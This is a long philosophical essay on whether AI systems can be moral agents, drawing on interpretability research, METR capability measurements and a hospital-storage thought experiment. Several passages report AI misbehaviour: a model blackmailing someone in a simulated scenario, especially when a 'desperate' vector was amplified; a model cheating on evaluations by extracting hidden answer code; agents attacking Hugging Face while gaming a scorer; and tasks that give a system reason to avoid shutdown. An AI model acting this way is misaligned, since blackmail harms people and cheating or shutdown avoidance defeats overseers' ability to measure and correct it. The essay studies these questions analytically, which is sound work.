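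Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them became a doctor and relieved a patient's pain because it was bad for the patient, few would deny that she had acted for a moral reason. Véliz could answer that the doctor still knows fear, grief and disappointment. The same answer applies to any human example, because everyone who can reason about morality has suffered in some way. Human examples therefore can't settle whether a being that had never felt anything could understand why suffering matters.

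Gudmunsen revises the familiar argument that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people recognise moral agents without seeing into their minds. Critics answer that people do know that other humans are conscious, so he restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. But people have had little practice deciding which non-humans are moral agents, so there is little evidence that they do it competently.

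Véliz shares Gervais and Nay's worry that people could shift blame from themselves onto machines. This is a reason to be careful with the term "moral agent", but it does not show that moral agency requires feeling. Her claim that algorithms cannot assess their objectives morally has become harder to defend because one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But the agent rejected another agent's plan, not the purpose for which OpenAI had built it, and Véliz could still say that it valued nothing.

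### A workspace inside a language model

According to global workspace theory, which is influential in neuroscience, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same role in Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

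A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers for each piece of text. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list at one layer affects the list at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

Here h is the list of numbers, E is the average, and the final list may belong to the same point in the text or a later one. Applying J to a list, followed by the model's usual procedure for choosing words, gives the words that the list tends to make the model say across many contexts. This method, called the Jacobian lens, can therefore identify concepts that the model is ready to talk about but does not mention.

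When a user told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. In its internal activity, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could report concepts of this kind, keep them active on request, reason with them and use them for different tasks. The concepts made up only a small part of the model's internal activity, but they contributed to its more complex reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at that reasoning.

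All these tests concern what the information does, so they are evidence about access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has felt experience. Concluding that it does would require assuming that anything with a workspace feels something, and the relation between access and feeling is disputed. Even someone who accepts that assumption has to decide how closely the workspace must resemble the brain's. The brain's workspace depends on activity that loops back between regions, but the model broadcasts its information in a single pass through its layers and has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input.

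The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's study evolved partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the study's findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experience. The findings matter more on Semler's account, because a model with this kind of access would meet one of her conditions for moral agency, whereas Himma and Véliz would still want evidence of feeling.

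### What emotion adds

A nurse may feel afraid of losing a patient, and a novelist can represent that fear while feeling calm. Fear moves the nurse if it changes what she notices and does, for example by making her check the monitor more often. A person can also feel fear without being moved to act, as when someone watching a horror film is afraid but stays in his seat.

Véliz takes from David Hume the idea that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She argues that an agent acts for a moral reason only if it cares about that reason, and that caring requires feeling. She writes that the "values" of an AI that felt nothing would be "items on a list", perhaps ranked by number. She quotes David Shoemaker, who says that an agent without any emotional investment would find all its options equal.

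Many of Hume's modern followers define a desire by what it does, so they would not agree that caring requires feeling. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and her desire leads her to look for one without any particular feeling of wanting. One can therefore accept Hume's claim that belief needs the help of desire and still think that an unfeeling machine could have desires. But wanting a marker is very different from caring about a person, which normally includes being upset when things go badly for them.

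An agent may also act well without caring. Suppose two hospital technicians check that a scan's original is readable before deleting its backup. One is worried about the patients and the other just follows a checklist. Both do the right thing, but only the worried technician shows that she values the patients' safety. Véliz adopts Nomy Arpaly's account, on which only the worried technician deserves moral praise, because she acts for the reason that makes the check right. A storage program with an automatic check would resemble the technician who follows the checklist.

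Emotions can also make people act worse. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration do not cloud their decisions. But she also notes that emotions help people quickly recognize when a situation raises a moral question. An agent may therefore not need to care to act well in situations its designers prepared for. In other situations, it would need something in place of emotion to make it notice what matters.

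### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths are the usual human test case because they can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but show little guilt, remorse or sympathy. Véliz, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, argues that they know what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. Since they are also not to blame for being this way, she denies that they are full moral agents.

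Psychopaths are sentient, so their example can't show that a moral agent must be sentient. At most, it shows that intelligence and sentience together are not enough for moral agency. Véliz accepts this and suggests that a moral agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which require sentience. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This correlation fits her view but does not show that feeling less pain makes people callous.

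Jeanette Kennett argues that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people, she claims, lack empathy but are capable of moral judgement. Elisa Aaltola replies by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. She relies on research that finds plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy in psychopaths, and the reverse in autistic people. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Both arguments generalise about large and varied groups.

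Semler thinks psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. They may understand that an act is wrong and do it anyway, or lack the motivation to act on what they understand. Criminal courts usually take a similar view, since they convict psychopathic offenders who feel no remorse. This is a problem for Himma, because his condition, applied strictly, would exempt from blame anyone who could never feel shame.

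The case would be hard to apply to machines even if everyone agreed that psychopaths were not moral agents. Psychopaths differ from other people in more than their emotions, such as in how impulsive they are, so their lack of emotion might not be why they aren't moral agents. They also have selfish desires that guilt and sympathy would normally restrain. The storage program has no such desires, and it takes no account of patients only because its programmers never gave it any information about them.

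### Emotion concepts in language models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experienced it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's internal activity over these stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity linked to that emotion.

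The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, the readings changed when the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous and left the other words unchanged. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) takes a different precaution against confusing emotions with words. It used input texts without emotion words, guided a model to express various emotions and compared the model's internal activity.

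Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affected what the model preferred. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and turned its 4,032 answers into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

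The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option the model would choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the increase and about 15% after the decrease. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely matched the original correlation (0.85). The vectors therefore influence the model's stated preferences.

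They also influence harmful behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a simulated scenario in which the model could blackmail someone at a company. The model did so in 22% of cases normally, in 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and never when they did the opposite.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any felt experience. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this term is too strong. They argue that an emotion has to involve interpreting situations flexibly and has to reorganise how a person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude. In their view, its emotion vectors influence what it writes just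 as any other information in the conversation does.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that each vector is too consistent, because human brains show no reliable pattern for each emotion. This objection is weaker, since averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector however much the individual cases varied. The point about reorganisation is stronger. A jump from 22% to 72% is a large change in a response's likelihood, one of the things they want to see, but the researchers produced it by intervening in the model, and it does not show a lasting change in the model's attention or speed. Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling, so further experiments could change their minds.

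It is also unclear whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and do not by themselves keep track of how any one character, including Claude, feels. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model could learn from human writing how fear, anger and joy are related without having an emotional life of its own. Changing a vector in such a model would still change its output, because the model uses these concepts to predict text. Better evidence would be a state that depended on the system's own history. For instance, if a model managed the hospital's storage, its "desperate" vector might rise as its attempts to free space failed, even when nothing it read was about desperation.

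### Three kinds of value in the hospital

Nobody has good reason to think that the storage program has felt experience or emotions, but the hospital could replace it with a language model with more of these features. If the new program could report what it was doing and weigh a patient's interests against the need for space, it would have useful access to its own states. If Semler is correct, this would affect whether people could sensibly judge its acts as right or wrong. Floridi and Sanders would say that people can already judge the storage program's acts this way, since their account of morality does not require a mind.

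The program might also represent a doctor's anxiety when it read her notes about a patient. This representation alone would not give the program values in any of the three senses. But if it led the program to keep the patient's scans even when the disks were nearly full, the patient's safety would be one of the ends guiding its conduct. Someone who defines desires by what they do could then say that the program valued the patient's safety, whereas Véliz would say that it had only acquired another item on its list.

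Felt experience mainly affects whether the program matters for its own sake. Himma and Véliz would add that only a program with felt experience could deserve blame for deleting the scan. But felt experience would not be enough, because a program could dread full disks without understanding anything about right and wrong.

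## Planning and will

A single deletion is poor evidence of what the storage program values. Version B may have deleted the scan to free space, to delete something permanently, or because it targets scans in particular. An observer can distinguish these possibilities only by changing the circumstances. If an engineer gives the program a way to compress old files, and it then frees the same space without deleting anything, its aim was probably to free space.

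In 1890, William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings move straight towards the magnet, but a card in the way stops them for good. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. He changes his route to reach the same goal, which is better evidence that he values being with her than any one step he takes. With a machine, the strength of such evidence depends partly on how the machine gets past the obstacle.

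### Reacting, searching and keeping a plan

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to pay off in which situations, but it does not represent the results that make them pay off. A system under goal-directed control represents how good each outcome would be and, separately, how likely each action is to produce it. It then picks the action with the highest expected value:

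value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × value of the outcome

New information about either part can change the choice at once, but a habit wears off gradually. Neither kind of control requires the system to settle anything in advance, whereas a plan in Bratman's sense does.

Suppose the technicians are about to start working nights, and the hospital posts the new rota where the program can read it.

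| How the program works | What it does when the rota changes | What this suggests about its values |
|---|---|---|
| It reacts, using what has worked before | Keeps deleting at night until enough files come back | Only that night deletions used to pay off |
| It searches, comparing the likely results of deleting at each hour | Moves its deletions to another hour at once | It ranks lasting deletions above reversed ones |
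| It keeps a plan to free two terabytes by Friday | Moves its deletions and turns down jobs that would use up the space | It gives this aim priority until Friday |

Version B belongs in the first row because it learned its timing by trial and error and does not use a rota. A long enough list of reactions could produce the same behaviour as a search in every situation the programmer had foreseen, so the most useful evidence comes from unforeseen situations.

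Dung also holds that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value, which means treating an outcome as worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. He counts this sensitivity as part of agency only if the system learned it, since a built-in sequence of steps need not be flexible. Many systems trained by reward meet this minimum because they are trained to maximise total reward over time rather than immediate reward.

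Because planners pursue some things only as means, a stable aim may not be an ultimate one. A program might clear the disks for weeks only so that doctors can upload new scans. If the hospital sent the new scans to a different server and the program stopped clearing the disks, it had been pursuing free space only as a means. Tradeoffs also provide evidence about a system's aims. If a program refuses a quick gain in space at noon to protect a larger one on Friday, an observer learns something about how much the program values the larger one that they could not learn if the two gains never conflicted.

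### What long tasks measure

The best-known measure of how large a task an AI system can complete is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

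P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

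The recent figures are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

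Results from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report, gives OpenAI's figures for its research staff. Agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run the models. These figures suggest that agents complete about half of OpenAI's tasks that would take a person roughly two to three hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so its figures don't measure the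 trend reliably either.

Even a perfect measure of a system's time horizon would not show how committed the system is to an aim. METR points out that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model acts, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault, than solving a thousand separate one-hour problems. This takes memory and planning, but the model receives its aim at the start and has no reason to reconsider it.

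In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring reduces the need for "sensible value judgments", no other agents interfere, and few tasks require a model to ration a scarce resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces people may be unsure what needs doing, and their goals can change along the way. In these conditions, a worker has to decide whether an aim is still worth pursuing. Commitment also doesn't require ability. Someone who practises the violin for forty years without ever playing well is committed to it, although she would score badly on a test of her playing.

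A high score can hide what a system is aiming at. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the cheating attempts were scored. If a cheat counts as a success, the horizon includes tasks that the model never did in the intended way. A model that cheats whenever it can may still be pursuing something steadily, but its aim is probably the score rather than the task the score is supposed to measure.

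In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on long, difficult tasks to find out how much the model might speed up AI research. METR said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

A test of commitment would have to give the system reasons to stop. Researchers could interrupt it and see whether it returns to the task, offer it an easier goal, or give it an obvious way to score well without doing the task. They could also tell it halfway through that the task no longer serves a purpose. On Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment, a system should drop an aim once the reason for it has gone, so continuing after that would show rigidity rather than commitment.

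### Choosing, controlling and endorsing

A person needs more than a plan to have what philosophers call a will. Suppose a woman on a diet is offered cake or fruit. She can choose, since both are within reach. She has control if she takes the fruit when she decides on fruit, and lacks it if she finds herself eating the cake anyway. She might also decide on the cake and eat it deliberately while wishing she did not want it. In that case she has chosen and controlled what she did without endorsing the desire behind it.

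In 1971, Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on the capacity to have desires about one's own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is about another desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who does not want to take it. Frankfurt uses the term "volition" for a more specific kind of second-order desire, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict who hates his addiction has a volition, because he wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean. If his craving moves him to take the drug instead, he acts against the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

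Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, place Frankfurt's idea in the middle of three levels of agency:

- **Intentional agency:** the agent pursues goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. A program at this level might believe that the disks are filling up, want more space and intend to clear the archive.
- **Reflective agency:** the agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. The program might want to stop wanting space so much.
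- **Rational agency:** the agent can also ask whether its attitudes are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct. The program might conclude that space is not worth a patient's safety and resolve never to delete an only copy.

Long and colleagues use these levels to argue that some AI systems may soon matter for their own sake, perhaps without consciousness. They note that philosophers have more often connected these capacities with moral agency, because an agent that cannot reason about its actions seems unable to answer for them. Dung similarly suggests that acting for reasons may require an agent to represent its reasons as reasons and approve or reject them.

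One of Long and colleagues' examples is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets itself goals, writes code to achieve them and keeps a library of the skills it learns. This is impressive planning, but Voyager's designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Choosing the next goal to serve that aim is different from judging whether the aim is good.

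### List on free will

Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* defines free will by three conditions, none of which requires endorsement. The system must be an intentional agent, it must sometimes have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentional states must cause its actions, in that they make a difference to them. List thinks observers should judge that a system meets these conditions if their best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them.

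The second condition seems to exclude ordinary software. If a program is deterministic, its exact state and its input fix what it does next, so it never has two options open. Even a language model that picks its words "at random" usually takes its random numbers from a calculation, and will repeat itself if someone restores the same starting number. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description:

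- Given the exact state *m*, only the action that *m* leads to is possible.
- Given the broader state *M*, every action that some exact state within *M* leads to is possible.

Suppose a language model manages a hospital's storage. The disks are nearly full, it represents both the old scans and the old letters as unused, and it has not yet decided which to delete. Many arrangements of its memory fit this description. Some lead it to delete the scans and others the letters, so both outcomes are possible at the level of beliefs and goals. List argues that this is the right level for questions about free will, because free will is a property of agents, and agents do not appear in descriptions of circuits. He makes the same argument about human beings and their brains. In *Free Will Is Real*, he told Horgan that nothing currently supports a deterministic picture of psychology.

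One objection is that the second option appears only because the description leaves out whatever decides the outcome. Floridi and Sanders's spectator, who sees only the columns of a chessboard, thinks captures happen at random for the same reason. List has to reply that the spectator's description makes chess harder to understand, while talk of beliefs and choices often explains conduct better than a list of physical states does. This is a good reason to keep using the language of choice. It is less clear that the agent therefore has a power to do otherwise, since with the memory exactly as it was, the program was always going to delete the scans. But if physics is deterministic, the same is true of people, so the objection can't count against software alone.

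List's third condition also depends on the level of description. Informing or persuading people is usually a better way to change what they do than intervening in their neurons. He concludes that mental states, rather than detailed brain states, are the "control variables" for human action. The hospital could run a similar test by telling the language model that the original scan is corrupted. If this reliably stops the model from deleting the backup, while no change to a few of its billions of numbers has such a predictable effect, its representation of the scan is a control variable. An engineer has to edit the rule to change what version A does.

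This theory does not give free will to everything that selects the best option. List denies it to thermostats and simple chess computers because explanations that do not mention choice work just as well for them and may be simpler. Both versions of the storage program probably lack free will for the same reason. A system might have free will if it were so complex that nobody could practically explain it without mentioning choices.

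It would be strange if a program lost its free will because an engineer found a shorter explanation of its behaviour. List can avoid this by treating a good explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. He compares the explanation to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not give her the ability. On that reading, the engineer's discovery shows that the program never had free will.

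Researchers disagree about how to apply the theory. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study by Frank Martela, who examined two agents powered by language models and concluded that such systems meet all three conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List's conditions are necessary but yield only "functional autonomy". On this view, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which requires conscious experience and emotions such as resentment.

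Requiring that an agent be able to revise its goals adds a condition that List left out, and it explains why many people would hesitate to call even a very capable planner free. Also requiring consciousness is open to the same doubts as Véliz's argument that moral agents must be able to feel. List separates free will from both consciousness and moral responsibility. He thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought that other animals arguably lack.

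### Could the program reject its own rule?

Neither version of the storage program can reject the rule that it must keep 20% of its space free. Both follow the rule, but neither has any representation of it as something that could be better or worse. To reject it, the program would need four additions:

1. a representation of the rule and of its own part in carrying it out;
2. information about what its deletions do to patients, including whether a readable original exists;
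3. a standard by which the rule could turn out to be a bad one;
4. the power to suspend or change the rule when it fails by that standard.

Suppose the programmers add all four. The new program reviews its deletions every night. It finds that it has erased the only good copy of a scan, and it stops deleting, even though free space has fallen to 12%.

Sceptics can say that the program has merely followed another rule. The programmers ranked patient safety above storage, and the program applied their ranking, much as a boiler shuts down when a safety valve overrides its thermostat. A "second-order desire" is easy to build if all it takes is one setting that can switch off another. Adding a third setting to review the second would not help, because the programmers would have written that one too. In 1975, Gary Watson raised a similar difficulty for Frankfurt's account of people. If a second-order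 desire is just another desire, it is unclear why it should count as the person's own any more than the first one did, and a third-order desire would raise the same question.

Defenders of the program can use Watson's difficulty to support their case. People also judge their desires by standards that they did not invent, and their reviews of themselves have to stop somewhere. If people can still have wills, then the program's review can't show that it lacks one just by following rules. On this view, what matters is how the review works. A safety valve responds to one condition that its designer chose, whereas a person who reconsiders a habit can take account of things nobody prepared her for, decide that the habit is sound, and later question the standard she used by comparing it with other things she cares about. Because she can test each standard against the others, none has to rank above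 the rest.

The defenders have the stronger argument, but only for a program that does much more than the one just described. If it stops deleting only when a field contains "no readable original", it merely has one more rule. The case for a will would be stronger if the program also kept a file because a doctor's note suggested that a court might need it, though nobody had mentioned courts to it, and if it later concluded that its own caution was filling the disks and delaying new scans. It would also have to act on these conclusions. A language model can write a persuasive criticism of its instructions when a user asks for one and an equally persuasive defence a minute later, and neither is an endorsement unless it lasts and affects what the model does.

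Such a program would plausibly meet List's conditions and have at least the outward marks of reflective and rational agency. Sceptics could still object that its designers had arranged for it to reason this way, but that objection concerns its origins, not how its will works. The hospital might have the more practical worry that a program that can reject the storage rule for good reasons can also reject the check on originals for bad ones. A cautious manager might well prefer the extra rule for that reason.

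## Whether a designed system can be an agent in its own right

A program that learns to question its storage rule still owes that ability to its designers. Some philosophers think this stops it from being an agent in its own right. They argue that its goals belong to its makers, that designing a mind is too much like brainwashing one, or that a true agent has to produce and maintain itself.

### Borrowed goals

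Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems depend on human goals even when they work without supervision. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is autonomous, in the sense that matters for agency, only if it pursues or sets goals.
2. People set its overall goals when they design it, and any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve these.
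3. An agent in the full sense pursues goals of its own.
4. Therefore an AI system is not an agent in the full sense, and cannot be morally responsible.

Popa allows that such a system may be an agent in a minimal sense. She imagines software that monitors patients' mental health. When a patient's answers are ambiguous, it assumes a high risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. The code explains how the software reaches this decision, but the decision makes sense only because its designers wanted people in distress to seek help. Popa takes the same view of artificial organisms. If scientists made some that could reproduce, the offspring would serve the research project, perhaps by saving the cost of building each generation from scratch.

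A person who pursues someone else's goal is usually still an agent. A nurse follows her hospital's policies, and a man may become a doctor because his parents wanted him to. Popa could answer that these people have their own reasons for taking up the goal, such as a salary, and that they could give it up. Neither version of the storage program can give up the 20% target. But that would be equally true if nobody had chosen the target, so the problem is not that somebody else chose it.

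The second premise is harder to defend when a system's goals emerge in training. In what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps the skills it has learned but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. For example, the CoinRun program still ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin. Its designers wanted it to collect the coin, and running to the end no longer achieved that. The goal of reaching the end was therefore neither theirs nor a sub-goal of theirs.

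Popa treats comparable cases as failures at the assigned task. If the monitoring software in her example classifies a patient as recovered too early, she concludes that it needs better programming or training. This is sound advice for designers, but anyone who used the designers' goal to predict the CoinRun program's path would be wrong.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also holds, following Aristotle, that people impose an artefact's ends from outside. For Aristotle, an oak grows and reproduces by nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie explains how a system can nevertheless come to pursue things that nobody asked for. Some follow from what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning that an end can be achieved only if certain conditions hold. A system can't finish a long task if someone switches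 it off, so the task may give it a tendency to avoid being switched off. Others arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the system's surroundings combine in a way that nobody planned.

Version B's preference for the night is of the necessary kind, because space that the technicians take back does not help the program meet its target. Popa can therefore call it a sub-goal. But the hospital wanted free space and also wanted its technicians to be able to restore files, and the program serves the first goal by defeating the second. The CoinRun program's goal is accidental. It arose only because the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

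The agents that broke into Hugging Face are harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking skills, but if METR is right, their main goal was to understand the scorer. Popa could call this a sub-goal of getting a high score, but OpenAI did not want them to get a high score by cheating.

A goal that a machine acquires through a quirk of its training does not automatically belong to the machine either, because the machine did not choose it any more than it chose the goals in its specification. The borrowed-goals argument fails as a general case against designed agents, but its critics still have to explain what would make a goal the machine's own. An obvious candidate is the ability to endorse or reject the goal on reflection, but designers could build in that ability too.

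### Implanted desires

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares design with covert manipulation. He begins with Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara comes to believe that a construction machine is making the girl in her care ill, and that she can destroy it only by giving up some of the fluid she needs to work properly. She decides for herself what to do, but she does so as something built to be a companion. Courtenage's argument can be set out like this:

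1. People are not responsible for acting on beliefs and desires that someone else has secretly implanted in them.
2. A machine bases its choices on beliefs and desires that its designers determined in advance.
3. Design does not differ from covert manipulation in any way that matters to responsibility.
4. Therefore a machine is not responsible for what it chooses.

This conclusion is about responsibility, not agency in general. A brainwashed assassin still acts when he takes aim, fires and hides the gun. At most, the argument shows that a designed system is not a moral agent, and only under definitions that require moral agents to be responsible.

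People also design companies for a purpose, so the argument could imply that companies are not responsible for what they do, although people commonly hold them responsible. Courtenage replies that companies make their choices through human members, who can choose freely, whereas machines have no such members. He allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design were abstract enough to have little influence on its choices.

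The best-known arguments from manipulation are about people, not machines. Derk Pereboom argues that nobody is responsible for anything if earlier causes determine everything people do. In his example, Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. Plum can respond to moral reasons, and no irresistible desire forces him to act. Pereboom gives four versions of the story, which differ only in where the selfishness comes from. The last column of the table adds the kind of machine that each version most resembles.

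| Case | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning | Nearest machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain as he decides | A program that an operator alters while it runs |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | A program whose designers wrote its aims into the code |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly before he could resist | A model that people train with rewards and corrections |
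| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything | A program that evolves without anyone choosing its aims |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. Whether the programming happens seconds or decades before the murder seems to make no difference, so Plum is not responsible in case 2. The strict training in case 3 can fix his character as firmly as programming, and ordinary causes determine his decision just as completely in case 4. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and that nobody else would be responsible in a world like case 4's.

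Someone who wants to excuse machines but still blame people can't accept Pereboom's whole argument. They need a relevant difference between case 2 and case 4, and they also have to decide what to say about case 3. Language models make this difficult. Companies shape them partly by rewarding and correcting their answers, which resembles a strict upbringing, but the training directly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which is more like brain surgery.

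Alfred Mele's zygote argument does without any interference in a person's life. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would lead to it, and assembles that zygote atom by atom inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, after careful thought, he decides to do exactly what Diana planned. The argument then runs:

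1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of the way Diana produced his zygote.
2. In a deterministic world, no relevant difference separates Ernie's zygote from any other.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

Like a designed machine, Ernie had no earlier self for Diana to tamper with. But Diana can foresee thirty years of Ernie's behaviour, which no programmer can do for a system. Gudmunsen points out that Pereboom's neuroscientists are closer to real designers because they can make mistakes.

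### Whether an agent's history matters

Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, but they disagree about whether people can be responsible when they have been manipulated. Another of Mele's examples illustrates this disagreement. Ann is a philosopher who has always enjoyed working hard. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, so the dean has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is surprised that she now loves hard work, but she fully approves of the change. From then on, the two women think and choose in the same way.

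On a non-historical theory, responsibility depends only on what someone is like when she acts, such as whether she responds to reasons and endorses the desires she acts on. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold theories of this kind, which imply that Beth can be as responsible as Ann. On a historical theory, responsibility also depends on how the person came to be that way. Mele and John Martin Fischer hold that Beth is not responsible in the way Ann is, because the scientists bypassed her ability to form and revise her values.

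Fischer, a historical theorist, excuses manipulated agents like Beth but not designed agents like Ernie. He argues that the scientists overrode values Beth already had, whereas Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override, so Ernie's way of reasoning has been his own from the start. Fischer takes the same view of Plum in case 2, and Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that Ernie is responsible. Gudmunsen disagrees about both Ernie and Plum, although he thinks some kinds of design would leave an agent responsible.

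| What responsibility depends on | Is Beth responsible? | Is Ernie responsible? | What a designer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent is like now (Frankfurt, Watson) | Yes | Yes | Give the machine the right capacities |
| That, and nobody having overridden its values (Fischer) | No | Yes | Give it the capacities, then leave its values alone |
| That, and not having the wrong kind of design (Gudmunsen) | No | No | Also avoid fixing its aims too closely |

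All these theories leave room for a responsible machine, but some demand much more of its designer than others. Theories on which responsibility requires determinism to be false also leave room for one, provided that the machine has real alternatives when it chooses. Fischer's view has the odd consequence that a machine's original design might leave it fully responsible, but an update that replaced its values a year later would seem to do to it what the scientists did to Beth.

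Supporters of the strictest view still need to say how designed agents differ from everyone else. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä say that the kind of thing that determined an agent's character matters, not whether anything determined it. Gudmunsen objects that this appeal to compatibilism does not settle whether designed agents differ from ordinary people in a relevant way.

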